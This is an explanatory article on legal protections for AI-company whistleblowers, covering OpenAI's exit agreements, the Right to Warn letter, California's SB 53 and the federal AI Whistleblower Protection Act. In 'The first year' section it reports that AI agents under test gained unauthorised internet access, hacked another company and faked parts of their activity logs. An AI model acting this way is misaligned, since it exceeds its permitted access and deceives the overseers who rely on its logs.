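# Whistleblower protections for AI company employees: the Right to Warn letter and the laws that followed

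## OpenAI's exit agreements and the Right to Warn letter

Whistleblower protections are laws that forbid employers to retaliate against whistleblowers, workers who report wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it. Retaliation is any penalty for making such a report, from threats and demotion to dismissal. These protections became a prominent issue in AI in 2024, when current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, two of the companies building the most capable ("frontier") AI systems, complained publicly that their contracts barred them from discussing risks that no law yet addressed. California has since passed legislation, and bills are pending in Congress.

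Any whistleblower law has to specify which workers it covers, what they may report, to whom, and what they can recover if the employer retaliates. A protected channel is a recipient to whom a worker can report with legal protection, such as a manager, an attorney general or a member of Congress. Whistleblower laws commonly require the worker to have a reasonable belief, meaning good grounds for the report even if it later proves wrong.

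Legal protection can depend as much on who receives a disclosure as on what it contains. In autumn 2026 OpenAI fired three researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI-safety organisation. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) reports comments on the general legal position from Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the Institute for Law & AI, who did not know what the researchers had shared. Bullock said existing law protects California whistleblowers who go to the government, law enforcement or someone inside the company, but he knew of no law that protects a disclosure to an outside safety group.

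The United States has no single whistleblower statute. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, explain that federal laws for private-sector workers cover specific forms of wrongdoing, and that most state laws, though not New York's, protect only reports that someone broke the law. The statute for federal government employees also protects reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, even if the danger involves no breach of law. A few private industries have similar protections. Railroad workers, for example, can report hazardous safety or security conditions, as Bullock and Arnold (2025) note in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*. No such rule covered AI developers' employees in 2024, and California's general whistleblower statute, which mattered most to them, protected only reports of legal violations.

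### What OpenAI asked leavers to sign

On 17 May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was making departing employees choose between their vested equity and their freedom to criticise the company. OpenAI was then a private company worth about $80 billion, and its employees often received most of their expected pay as equity, a share in the company or its profits. Equity vests on a schedule, and staff in Silicon Valley treat it as earned pay once it has vested.

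OpenAI gave departing employees a general release, which gives up legal claims against the employer, along with a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) and a non-disparagement agreement. The NDA barred them from revealing the company's confidential information, and the non-disparagement agreement barred them from criticising the company, even on the basis of public facts. According to a Vox report quoted by Willison (2024), the ban on criticism lasted for life, and even acknowledging that the NDA existed violated it, so former employees could not explain their silence.

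In at least two cases, the exit documents expired after seven days. When employees asked for an extra week or two to find a lawyer, OpenAI's representatives pushed back and reminded them that not signing could affect their equity. A separation letter required anyone holding vested units to sign the release within 60 days to keep them. Parties to a contract normally each give something up, but here the leaver gave up the right to criticise OpenAI in exchange for equity the leaver already owned. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a Californian employment lawyer, called a threat to claw back vested equity "egregious and unusual".

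OpenAI could also put pressure on former employees without cancelling their equity. When one refused the first agreement and hired a lawyer, the company changed its approach and wrote that people who did not sign would be ineligible for future tender offers. In a tender offer, a private company lets current and former staff sell their equity, which they cannot sell on a stock exchange. Someone excluded from every tender offer would still own their units but have no obvious way to sell them. OpenAI could therefore use the equity as a threat while truthfully saying that it had never taken any back.

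The incorporation documents of the holding company that managed the equity gave OpenAI wide powers to do all this. OpenAI had absolute discretion over who could take part in a tender offer, and it could reduce the vested equity of anyone it dismissed to zero. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had signed the documents in April 2023. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* recounted that the leaked papers were hard to reconcile with Altman's statement, a few days earlier, that he had not known about the equity provision. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month before the story broke, so at least some of the leadership knew before the press did. Altman could still have signed the documents without noticing the clause.

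### Kokotajlo's refusal and OpenAI's retreat

Daniel Kokotajlo, the best-known person to refuse the agreement, joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher to forecast AI progress. In 2023 he told Altman that the company should "pivot to safety". According to Kokotajlo, Altman agreed but little changed. Kokotajlo resigned in April 2024, writing to his team that he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as its systems approached human-level intelligence.

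He then refused to sign the exit paperwork. In a New York Times report carried by the NZ Herald, he said his vested equity was worth about $1.7 million, the vast majority of his net worth, and he was prepared to lose all of it. Refusing preserved his right to criticise OpenAI, but he still could not reveal its secrets, because the confidentiality obligations he had accepted when he joined still applied. Few employees could afford to give up that much money, and most of those who faced the choice signed.

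OpenAI backed down within a week of the first report. On 18 May Altman wrote that the company had never clawed back vested equity and never would, and that this was one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed" while running it. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024) reported that he and other executives took questions from staff on 22 May. The next day OpenAI promised former employees that it would not cancel any vested units, whether or not they had signed an exit agreement, according to a message quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). OpenAI also dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released former staff from existing clauses, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual".

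These concessions were substantial and covered people in Kokotajlo's position, but they had gaps. Anyone whose agreement was mutual, meaning the company had also promised not to criticise the employee, stayed bound by it. OpenAI also made no commitment on tender offers. It said only that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that it did not expect this to change.

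More importantly, Bullock and Arnold point out that OpenAI's promise did not change the law that had let it propose such terms, and that any other frontier company could still propose them. A court might well refuse to enforce such terms against a genuine whistleblower, but an employee has to decide whether to speak before any court has ruled, knowing that a lawsuit could follow. The US Government Accountability Office likewise notes in *Protections for Whistleblowers and Others* (2026) that workers who want to alert federal agencies may worry about what their agreements allow.

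Former employees can also still depend financially on the company. In July 2026 Ho, a former OpenAI researcher who had just founded his own company, told Fortune (2026) that he was "stressing" about his vested but still locked-up OpenAI equity, which made up a "huge proportion" of his net worth. This isn't improper, since private-company equity is usually hard to sell, but it means that a former employee can have a great deal to lose from falling out with the company, even if nobody makes a threat.

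### The letter of 4 June 2024

Less than two weeks after OpenAI released its former staff, 13 people published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, and two were from Google DeepMind. Seven gave their names: Jacob Hilton, Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler, all formerly of OpenAI; Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind; and Neel Nanda, who still worked at Google DeepMind and had earlier worked at Anthropic, another AI company. The other six, four current and two former OpenAI employees, signed anonymously. Nanda was the only one of the five current employees to sign by name. Kokotajlo said that the OpenAI employees feared retaliation. The AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientist Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

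The signatories argued that AI companies hold a great deal of non-public information about what their systems can do, how well their safeguards work and how large the various risks are. They said the companies have only weak obligations to share this information with governments, none to share it with the public, and strong financial reasons to avoid oversight. As long as that remains so, they argued, current and former employees are among the few people who can hold the companies to account. But confidentiality agreements stop employees from raising concerns with anyone except the company itself, which may be the source of the problem. Ordinary whistleblower protections also "focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks that concerned the signatories were "not yet regulated".

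Bullock and Arnold give a hypothetical example of this second problem. A company trains a model that beats its competitors. A routine internal test finds that users can, with some effort, get the model to plan and carry out devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure to release, the company adds safeguards that its own staff think are easy to get around, and misdescribes the test results in public. An employee reports the real results in confidence to a suitable government agency, and the company fires the employee. The company may have broken a law, because American criminal law is broad and a prosecutor might find a violation after a disaster. But the employee needs to know beforehand whether it did, and Bullock and Arnold doubt that the employee would have any legal recourse.

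The signatories did not ask legislators to fix this. They asked the companies to commit to four principles, each with limits built in.

1. **No gagging of risk-related criticism.** A company would neither make nor enforce an agreement that forbids criticism of it over risk-related concerns, and it would not retaliate for such criticism by "hindering any vested economic benefit". That wording is wide enough to catch exclusion from a tender offer as well as cancellation. It leaves a company free to restrict criticism on subjects that have nothing to do with risk.
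2. **An anonymous process.** Current and former employees would have a "verifiably anonymous" way to raise risk-related concerns with the company's board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation that has the relevant expertise. The word "verifiably" matters here, because staff who use an ordinary company hotline have to take the company's word that nobody is tracing them.
3. **A culture of open criticism.** Staff could raise risk-related concerns about the company's technologies with those same bodies and also with the public, so long as trade secrets and other intellectual property stay protected.
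4. **No retaliation for going public as a last resort.** A company would not punish people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed. The signatories accepted that nobody should release confidential information unnecessarily, and that once an adequate anonymous process exists, employees should try it first. Until then, they wanted employees to keep the freedom to go to the public.

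This last principle is the most demanding, and later drew the most criticism, because it covers information that an employee has promised to keep secret. It also does not specify who decides whether a process is adequate or has failed.

The group wanted more than a voluntary commitment, which would rely on companies it did not trust to police themselves. Kokotajlo told the New York Times that AI needed some democratically accountable and transparent governance structure. The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, who had earlier advised the Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen, represented the group without pay. He called employees "an important line of safety defence" that would be lost if they could not speak without retribution.

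OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held replied in general terms, saying that the company was proud of its safety record, agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial" and would keep engaging with governments and civil society. Held added that employees already had ways to express concerns, including an anonymous integrity hotline. The hotline partly met the letter's call for an anonymous process, but the signatories had also wanted a way to raise concerns with regulators and an independent body. Verma and Tiku reported in *Current and former AI employees warn of the technology's dangers* that neither Anthropic nor Google, which owns Google DeepMind, immediately responded to the Washington Post's request for comment.

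### The complaint to the SEC

While the letter's signatories asked for new commitments, one or more anonymous whistleblowers argued that OpenAI's agreements broke an existing rule. They filed a complaint with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates financial markets, then wrote to its chair, Gary Gensler, on 1 July 2024. The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* (2024) made the complaint public on 13 July.

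Rule 21F-17 comes from the whistleblower programme that Congress created after the 2008 financial crisis. Its text, in eCFR's *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*, forbids anyone to take "any action to impede" a person from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible securities law violation. This includes enforcing, or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality agreement to stop such communication, with an exception for certain information covered by a lawyer's duties to a client. Most whistleblower protections apply after someone has spoken up and suffered for it, but under Rule 21F-17, as Sayidali and colleagues explain, imposing a silencing agreement is itself a violation, even if it never silences anyone. The rule also applies to private companies, and the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) warned them to check their contracts.

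Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), a statement by the whistleblowers' own law firm, lists four alleged violations:

- The non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC.
- Employees needed the company's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities.
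- Employees had to keep the agreements themselves confidential, although the agreements contained violations.
- Employees had to waive the compensation that Congress intended for whistleblowers.

The waiver could have cost an employee a lot of money, because the SEC pays whistleblowers a share of the penalties their information brings in. By mid-2025 it had awarded more than $2.2 billion in total. The OpenAI whistleblowers asked the SEC to inspect every company contract that contained an NDA, fine OpenAI for each improper agreement, and make it tell past and current staff about their right to report.

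By then OpenAI had already promised to change its agreements, so it mattered whether the SEC could still penalise a company that made such corrections late. The whistleblowers' lawyers relied on the SEC's first case of this kind, in 2015, when the agency penalised the contractor KBR even though it had agreed to correct its wording and contact the people who had signed. The law firm Foley & Lardner is somewhat more optimistic for companies, saying that correcting the language and writing to those affected can reduce a penalty and may occasionally avoid one.

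The threat of enforcement was credible. By November 2024, the SEC had brought 32 actions over attempts to impede reporting, 11 of them in the 2024 fiscal year, according to The Anti-Fraud Coalition's *GAO Report Highlights Federal Protections for Whistleblowers*. A unit of JPMorgan Chase paid the largest penalty for impeding reports, $18 million, over confidentiality agreements with clients. The games company Activision Blizzard is a closer parallel to OpenAI because it had required departing employees to tell it if a regulator contacted them. It paid $35 million in 2023 in a settlement that also covered separate charges about its disclosure controls.

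No outcome of the OpenAI complaint has become public. An SEC spokesperson told Law360 that the agency does not comment on whether a whistleblower submission exists (*SEC Urged To Investigate OpenAI For Anti-Whistleblower NDAs*, 2024), so an inquiry may have closed, may be continuing or may never have begun. Only the SEC may bring an action under Rule 21F-17, according to its *Whistleblower Protections* page. Even a successful action would have a limited effect on AI safety, because the rule protects reports about securities violations. An engineer who believes that a model is dangerous could not use the rule on that basis alone, but could if the company had misled investors about the danger.

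Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican who has campaigned against restrictive NDAs for over a decade, took up the complaint. On 1 August 2024, after two calls between his staff and OpenAI's, Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman with three questions and a deadline of 15 August. He asked whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive provisions, and for copies of the new agreements if so. He asked how many SEC investigations the company had faced since the start of 2023, and how each had ended. He also asked how many employees had requested OpenAI's permission to disclose information to federal authorities, and whether OpenAI had granted it. If the consent clause had operated as the whistleblowers alleged, there might be a record of these requests. If there were no requests, employees might have had nothing to report, or the clause might have deterred them from reporting. Grassley's office later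 cited the letter as background to the federal AI whistleblower bill he introduced in May 2025.

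## State law: California's SB 1047 and SB 53

California's general whistleblower statute, Labor Code section 1102.5, covers employees in every industry. It forbids employers to retaliate against an employee who has reasonable cause to believe that information reveals a violation of law and reports it to a government agency, a manager or a colleague with authority to investigate. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), where Bullock works, describes two gaps that matter for AI. Section 1102.5 leaves out contractors, although frontier companies often hire them to probe models for flaws and run safety evaluations. It also doesn't protect employees who report dangers that break no law.

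### SB 1047 and the veto

State senator Scott Wiener first tried to close these gaps in 2024 with SB 1047, a broad bill that would have required safety protocols, outside audits and the ability to shut a model down. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the bill's whistleblower clauses would have let employees report noncompliance to the state's Labor Commissioner or Attorney General. The San Francisco Public Press reported in a December 2025 investigation that the bill would also have protected contractors, advisers and board members, and let them report a risk of serious harm before any harm occurred.

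Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. In the long passage of his veto message that the committee reprinted, he objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security while smaller, equally dangerous models escaped regulation. He also objected that it applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large system. None of these objections concerned whistleblowers, but the veto also blocked the bill's protections for them.

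Newsom then convened a group of experts, who reported in June 2025. They observed that a company can take a clear risk and violate its own safety policy without breaking the law, for example by skipping promised checks before releasing a model. They suggested that legislators consider protecting a broader range of reports.

### What SB 53 protects

Newsom signed Wiener's second bill, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The law applies to frontier developers, which are companies that have trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A "large" frontier developer also has annual revenue above $500 million, counting its affiliates.

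The act gives these companies new duties and adds a whistleblower chapter, sections 1107 to 1107.2, to the Labor Code. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. All frontier developers must publish a report when they release a new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. They must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

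These duties matter to whistleblowers because section 1102.5 protects reports of lawbreaking, and SB 53 greatly increased the number of ways an AI company can break the law. For example, a large developer that ignores its own safety framework is now breaking the law, where in 2024 it was only breaking a promise, so any employee can report it. SB 53 gives "covered employees" additional rights.

| | Any employee | Covered employee |
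|---|---|---|
| **What they may report** | A suspected breach of SB 53 or another law | The same, plus a danger from a catastrophic risk, even if it breaks no law |
| **To whom** | A government or law enforcement agency, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate | For a lawful danger: the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with authority to investigate |
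| **Main source of the right** | Section 1102.5 | Section 1107.1 |

A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, and the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) if the theft causes injury or property loss. LawAI notes that on a broad reading the definition includes anyone who works on information security, since they help prevent theft. On a narrow reading it could include only safety team members who work on catastrophic risks. Until a court decides, employees outside that team can't be sure whether they are covered. Kokotajlo's old job at OpenAI, forecasting AI progress, would be a borderline case.

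These employees may report a threat to public health or safety that is both "specific and substantial" and stems from a catastrophic risk. The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

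- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

LawAI doubts that a model's threat to cause hundreds of deaths would qualify under the single-incident rule if the deaths would occur at different times and through separate channels. The act excludes risks from lawful federal activity and from information already publicly available elsewhere in much the same form. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count towards the $1 billion.

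The chapter is broader than the rest of the act in one respect. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines catastrophic risk in terms of any "foundation model", meaning a general-purpose model trained on broad data, and sets no minimum for computing power. So once a company qualifies as a frontier developer, its covered employees can apparently also report catastrophic risks from its smaller models.

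Section 1107.1 of SB 53 protects an employee who has reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities "pose" a danger, so a warning can come before anyone is hurt. The employee doesn't have to prove that more than 50 people would die, but does need good grounds for thinking that the danger is on that scale. The San Francisco Public Press reported that the law protects most warnings only after someone has been hurt, but that seems to be a misreading. The requirement of actual injury appears in the definition of some critical safety incidents, which helps determine who counts as a covered employee and what companies must report to the state.

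### Reporting and retaliation

Section 1107.1, which FindLaw lists as in force, bars frontier developers from making or enforcing contracts that prevent these reports. An exit agreement like OpenAI's therefore could not lawfully stop a covered employee from reporting a catastrophic risk to the Attorney General. However, the section does not mention vested equity, so an employee who lost equity over a report would have to argue that the loss was retaliation.

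Large frontier developers must also run an internal process through which covered employees can report anonymously. The company must give the person who made the report monthly updates on its investigation and response. It must also share reports and responses with its officers and directors at least quarterly, except those whom a report accuses. This is part of the anonymous process that the Right to Warn letter requested, which would also have reached regulators and an independent body.

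LawAI points out that the act does not explicitly bar a company from trying to identify someone who uses the anonymous internal process, which may be easy if only a small group can use it. An employee may use the process in "good faith", but is protected from retaliation only if they have reasonable cause. Someone with a sincere but poorly supported worry could therefore use the process properly, lose their anonymity and have no claim under section 1107.1 if the company then fired them.

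The act does not define "federal authority", one of the outside bodies to which employees may report, and LawAI thinks the term may not include members of Congress. LawAI also criticises the act for not requiring reports to the Attorney General to be kept confidential. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, however, covered employees may use the Attorney General's existing whistleblower hotline, and the law on that hotline keeps a caller's identity confidential during the initial review.

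In an AI Whistleblower Initiative survey of frontier company employees, every respondent was "not very confident" or "not confident at all" that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. Ganz and Koch cite the survey in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, and Koch founded the Initiative. The Attorney General's office has since said it is hiring an AI expert.

An employee can sue a company that retaliates. The employee must first show that the report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal or other penalty. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard, that it would have done the same for legitimate, independent reasons. Putting this burden on the company helps employees a great deal, because the company holds most of the evidence about its own motives. A court can order temporary relief while the case continues, and must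 consider whether the retaliation would frighten other covered employees. It can also make a losing company pay the employee's legal fees.

LawAI puts the fine for retaliation at up to $10,000 per violation, compared with up to $1 million when a large developer breaches the act's transparency duties. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, $10,000 is 0.002% of that revenue. The threat of a lawsuit should matter more than the fine, though experts disagree about how much an employee could recover. LawAI expects a successful employee to receive damages. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, objects that SB 53 does not specify back pay, compensatory damages or punitive damages, and predicts long disputes over what courts can award. The act does preserve remedies under other California laws, so an employee would not have to rely on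 it alone.

### The September amendments

An earlier version of SB 53 would have protected many more people. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the California Legislature's analysis of the bill as it stood on 2 September 2025, describes protections for employees and contractors without limiting them to people in safety roles. By 5 September, amendments had removed contractors and added the narrow definition of a covered employee. Wiener's communications director told the San Francisco Public Press that the changes came out of discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. Wiener said he could not recall many of the details, and his office declined to say who had asked for the changes.

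The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations still opposed the whistleblower chapter after these changes. They argued that the state already had strong protections, and that tying them to illegal conduct set a clear standard. They also said that researchers often disagree about what is risky, so people would interpret "specific and substantial danger" differently. This worry about the wording is reasonable, but the new chapter was meant to protect reports of dangers that were legal, which existing law did not cover.

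Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, defended the narrower version. Gandhi told the San Francisco Public Press that if too many people had these protections, more might use them unfairly, and that AI companies had legitimate concerns about trade secrets. LawAI is otherwise critical of the definition but thinks it should lead to better-informed reports, because the people who handle critical safety incidents are probably best placed to judge a risk.

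The trade-secret argument seems weak against this law, since the act protects reports to managers and government officials, not to competitors or the press. The act also exempts these reports from public records requests, and the Attorney General must weigh trade secrets before passing a report on. The argument about expertise is stronger, but it doesn't explain why the amendments removed outside evaluators, who may know a model's dangers as well as any employee. Ganz and Koch note that a company can use NDAs to stop evaluators from taking a concern to a regulator, or even to the company's own board. They also argue that the act puts too much burden on individuals. A company must report many incidents after harm occurs, but it often has no duty to report a specific danger beforehand, so the warning depends on an employee who is willing to risk their job.

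### Which companies the act reaches

All of this applies only if the employer is a frontier developer. LawAI found that, as of 26 January 2026, the only publicly known frontier developers were OpenAI and xAI, and that OpenAI was the only large one. Anthropic, which had publicly supported the bill, was not on the list. The act may still apply to Anthropic, because the list covers only publicly known developers and a single model above the computing threshold is enough. Computing power used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning counts toward that threshold, along with the original training run.

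Computing power is also an imperfect guide to danger. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, developers may need less of it to build a model capable of catastrophic harm as training becomes more efficient. Employees of some companies might then never gain SB 53's protections, even while working on more dangerous systems. Employees may also not know how much computing power was used to train a given model. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) lists the selection of companies among the main choices California faces in implementing the act. The state's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can make them.

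### A test case

Bullock and Arnold imagine a company that misdescribed tests showing that users could carry out cyberattacks with its model. Their example is useful for seeing how these rules apply. Suppose the company is a large frontier developer in California, the attacks would cost tens of millions of dollars, and an engineer wants to tell the Attorney General.

Under section 1102.5 alone, the engineer could not safely report the danger, because no law clearly forbids a company from building a model that other people can misuse in this way. The engineer could safely report the misleading account only with reasonable cause to believe that it broke an existing law, such as one against deceiving investors, and few engineers could judge that without a lawyer.

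SB 53 doesn't protect a report of the danger either, even if the engineer is a covered employee. The damage is far below $1 billion. Even if it were $5 billion, the attacks would fall outside the three listed kinds of risk, because a human directs them and the model is doing what its user wants.

The misleading account is a stronger basis for a report. SB 53's general ban on false statements covers catastrophic risk, and these attacks don't fall into that category. But the law also bars a large developer from misleading people about whether it is following its safety framework. If a company committed in its framework to test for this kind of attack and fix any problems it found, then falsely said it had done so, any employee could report the breach. The real test results would be the evidence, so the Attorney General would also learn about the danger.

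The engineer's protection therefore depends on what the company chose to promise and publish. If its framework covered only larger attacks, or if it had not published the results, the engineer would have no clear protection under SB 53 for reporting the same danger.

### The first year

A cyberattack in summer 2026 showed how high the act's thresholds are. AI agents that OpenAI was testing gained unauthorised internet access and hacked another company, Hugging Face. According to Mission Local, the agents also faked parts of their activity logs. An official from the Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports, told a legislative hearing in August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. LawAI considered it "far from clear" whether the hack had to be reported.

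That disagreement matters for employees because the test for protection is whether their belief was reasonable. Someone who believed that OpenAI was failing in a duty to report the hack might have been protected even if the state later disagreed. OpenAI disclosed the hack itself. It then asked California to extend the act to serious incidents involving models still in training or evaluation (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The Attorney General has announced an investigation.

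No employee report or retaliation lawsuit under SB 53 appears to have become public since January 2026. The best-known allegation of a breach came from an outside group, the Midas Project, which accused OpenAI in February of violating the act when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, according to Fortune (2026). Because employees' reports are confidential, the lack of public cases is weak evidence of how often employees use the law. The Attorney General must publish anonymised information about the reports every year from 2027.

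### New York and Illinois

New York already had a broader rule than California's. Section 740 of its Labor Law protects workers who report what they reasonably believe to be a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", whether or not it breaks a law. LawAI notes that New York's protections extend to contractors and can apply even when the significant danger is to only one person. In the test case, an engineer in New York would not need to show $1 billion in damage or an attack without human direction. The engineer would have to connect the cyberattacks to health or safety, which would be easier if the attacks threatened hospitals than if they only cost banks money.

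New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, originally had whistleblower provisions. The version the legislature first passed in 2025 protected employees and contractors, with a penalty of $10,000 per violation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a revised act that December, and the San Francisco Public Press reported that New York would rely on its existing whistleblower law instead. Workers may lose little from the change, since the existing law, section 740, has neither SB 53's casualty threshold nor its restriction to safety staff.

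Illinois's SB 315, like the California and New York acts, requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents. A company that hid such an incident would be breaking the law, and an employee could report the violation. But the reporting requirement does not in itself protect an employee who does so.

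## The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

In May 2025, four months before Newsom signed SB 53, Senator Grassley introduced a broader bill in Congress. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), S. 1792, would give AI workers nationwide federal protection, including for reports of dangers that break no law. His cosponsors were fellow Republicans Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley and Democrats Chris Coons, Amy Klobuchar and Brian Schatz. According to Bullock and Arnold, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Jay Obernolte introduced the companion bill in the House, H.R. 3460. Neither bill has become law.

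Congress has often protected whistleblowers one industry at a time. Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* lists earlier laws for nuclear energy in 1978, airlines in 2000 and Wall Street in 2010. S. 1792 takes its complaints procedure from the airline law.

### What workers could report, and to whom

The bill would protect reports of an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation". The first is a lapse in security that could let someone, including a foreign entity, steal or otherwise acquire AI technology at or beyond the current state of the art. An employee who found a leading company's newest model poorly guarded could report the lapse without showing that anyone had tried to take the model or what a thief might do with it. A lapse involving a model well behind the state of the art wouldn't count.

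An AI violation can be a breach of federal law connected with developing, deploying or using AI. It can also be a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. This second kind doesn't have to break any law, and the bill sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage. Sayidali and colleagues note that courts have not required a catastrophe before a federal employee can use the "substantial and specific" test. But Bullock and Arnold expect that the test would probably not protect reports of highly speculative future harms.

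The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their role. It defines an employer as anyone engaged in commerce who pays them for work, with no threshold for computing power or revenue, so it would apply to a hospital or bank that uses AI as well as to every frontier company. Its definition of AI is also broad, but excludes common commercial products with AI built in, such as word processors.

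Workers could report to the Attorney General, a regulatory or law enforcement agency, any member or committee of Congress, a supervisor, or a colleague who they reasonably believe has authority to act. The bill also protects people who testify or help in an official investigation. It doesn't protect disclosures to the press or to outside safety groups.

The engineer in Bullock and Arnold's cyberattack example would be in a much stronger position under S. 1792, which has neither SB 53's damage threshold nor its list of qualifying risks. Crippling attacks on infrastructure would plausibly threaten public safety or national security, and the test results would make the danger specific. The company would argue that it had responded by adding safeguards, but the bill protects a worker who "reasonably believes" that there is a violation. The engineer would have good grounds for thinking the safeguards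 inadequate, since the company's own staff thought they were easy to get around.

### From dismissal to remedy

A worker who loses their job over a report would go through these steps:

1. **Complaint.** The worker files a complaint with the Labor Department. The bill applies the procedure in 49 U.S.C. 42121(b), the airline law, which gives a worker 90 days from the retaliation to file.
2. **Proof.** As under SB 53, the worker must show that the report was a "contributing factor" in the dismissal, and the company must then meet a higher standard of proof to show that it would have dismissed the worker anyway.
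3. **Court.** If the department hasn't made a final decision within 180 days, and the worker hasn't delayed the case in bad faith, the worker can sue in a federal district court. Either side can demand a jury.
4. **Remedy.** A worker who wins gets their job back with the same seniority, double back pay with interest, and compensatory damages, which include legal costs. The department or the court can add any other appropriate remedy.

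No contract can waive these rights, and a company can't require a worker to go through arbitration or mediation first. This matters because arbitration usually takes place in private.

The bill's time limits apply only to the lawsuit, and they are easy to misread. The bill bars a suit brought more than six years after the retaliation "or" more than three years after the worker knew, or should have known, the relevant facts, with a maximum of ten years. Read literally, this ends the claim when either period runs out. But the ten-year maximum would then never have any effect, which is a good reason to prefer the more generous reading, that the claim lasts until the later of the two dates. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026), a set of proposed amendments from the AI Whistleblower Initiative and the Center for AI Risk Management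 & Alignment (CARMA), a think tank, describes the limit this way, though the bill doesn't contain its phrase "whichever is later".

For a worker who knows immediately why the company fired them, the deadline to sue would be three years on the literal reading and six on the other. Either way, the worker must first complain to the Labor Department, and the bill doesn't extend the airline law's 90-day deadline for doing so. Someone who spent four months looking for a lawyer could therefore lose the claim years before the court deadline.

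### Proving the motive

A dismissal at OpenAI in January 2026 shows why the burden of proof matters. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the company fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to the issues she had raised and attributed it to "sexual discrimination against a male employee", which she denies.

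The public can't tell from these accounts which side is right. If S. 1792 had applied, she would first have had to show that her objections qualified for protection, for instance by showing that she reasonably believed OpenAI was failing to deal with a specific danger to children. She would then have had to show only that the objections contributed to her dismissal, and the short interval would have helped. OpenAI would have needed strong evidence that it would have dismissed her over the discrimination allegation alone. It could have won with a well-documented, independent complaint, even if her objections had also annoyed her managers.

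Gitau and colleagues want the law to go further and presume retaliation whenever a company acts against a worker within 90 days of a report. They point to SB 497, a California law that already does so. The change would help workers who have little evidence except the timing. A company could still rebut the presumption, so it could dismiss someone for genuine misconduct soon after a report.

### Criticisms of the drafting

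Most of the detailed criticism comes from people who want the bill to pass. Three of the four people who wrote the AIWI and CARMA proposals in July 2026 also wrote the August article by Sayidali and colleagues, so the proposals and the article don't independently support each other.

Gitau and colleagues would delete the bill's words "failure to appropriately respond", which refer to a company's response to a danger. They say that no comparable federal law has this requirement, that the bill doesn't define it, and that courts would need years to settle its meaning. They also argue that a whistleblower would have to show both that the danger existed and that the response was inadequate, while a company could defend itself by pointing to any response, even a cosmetic one.

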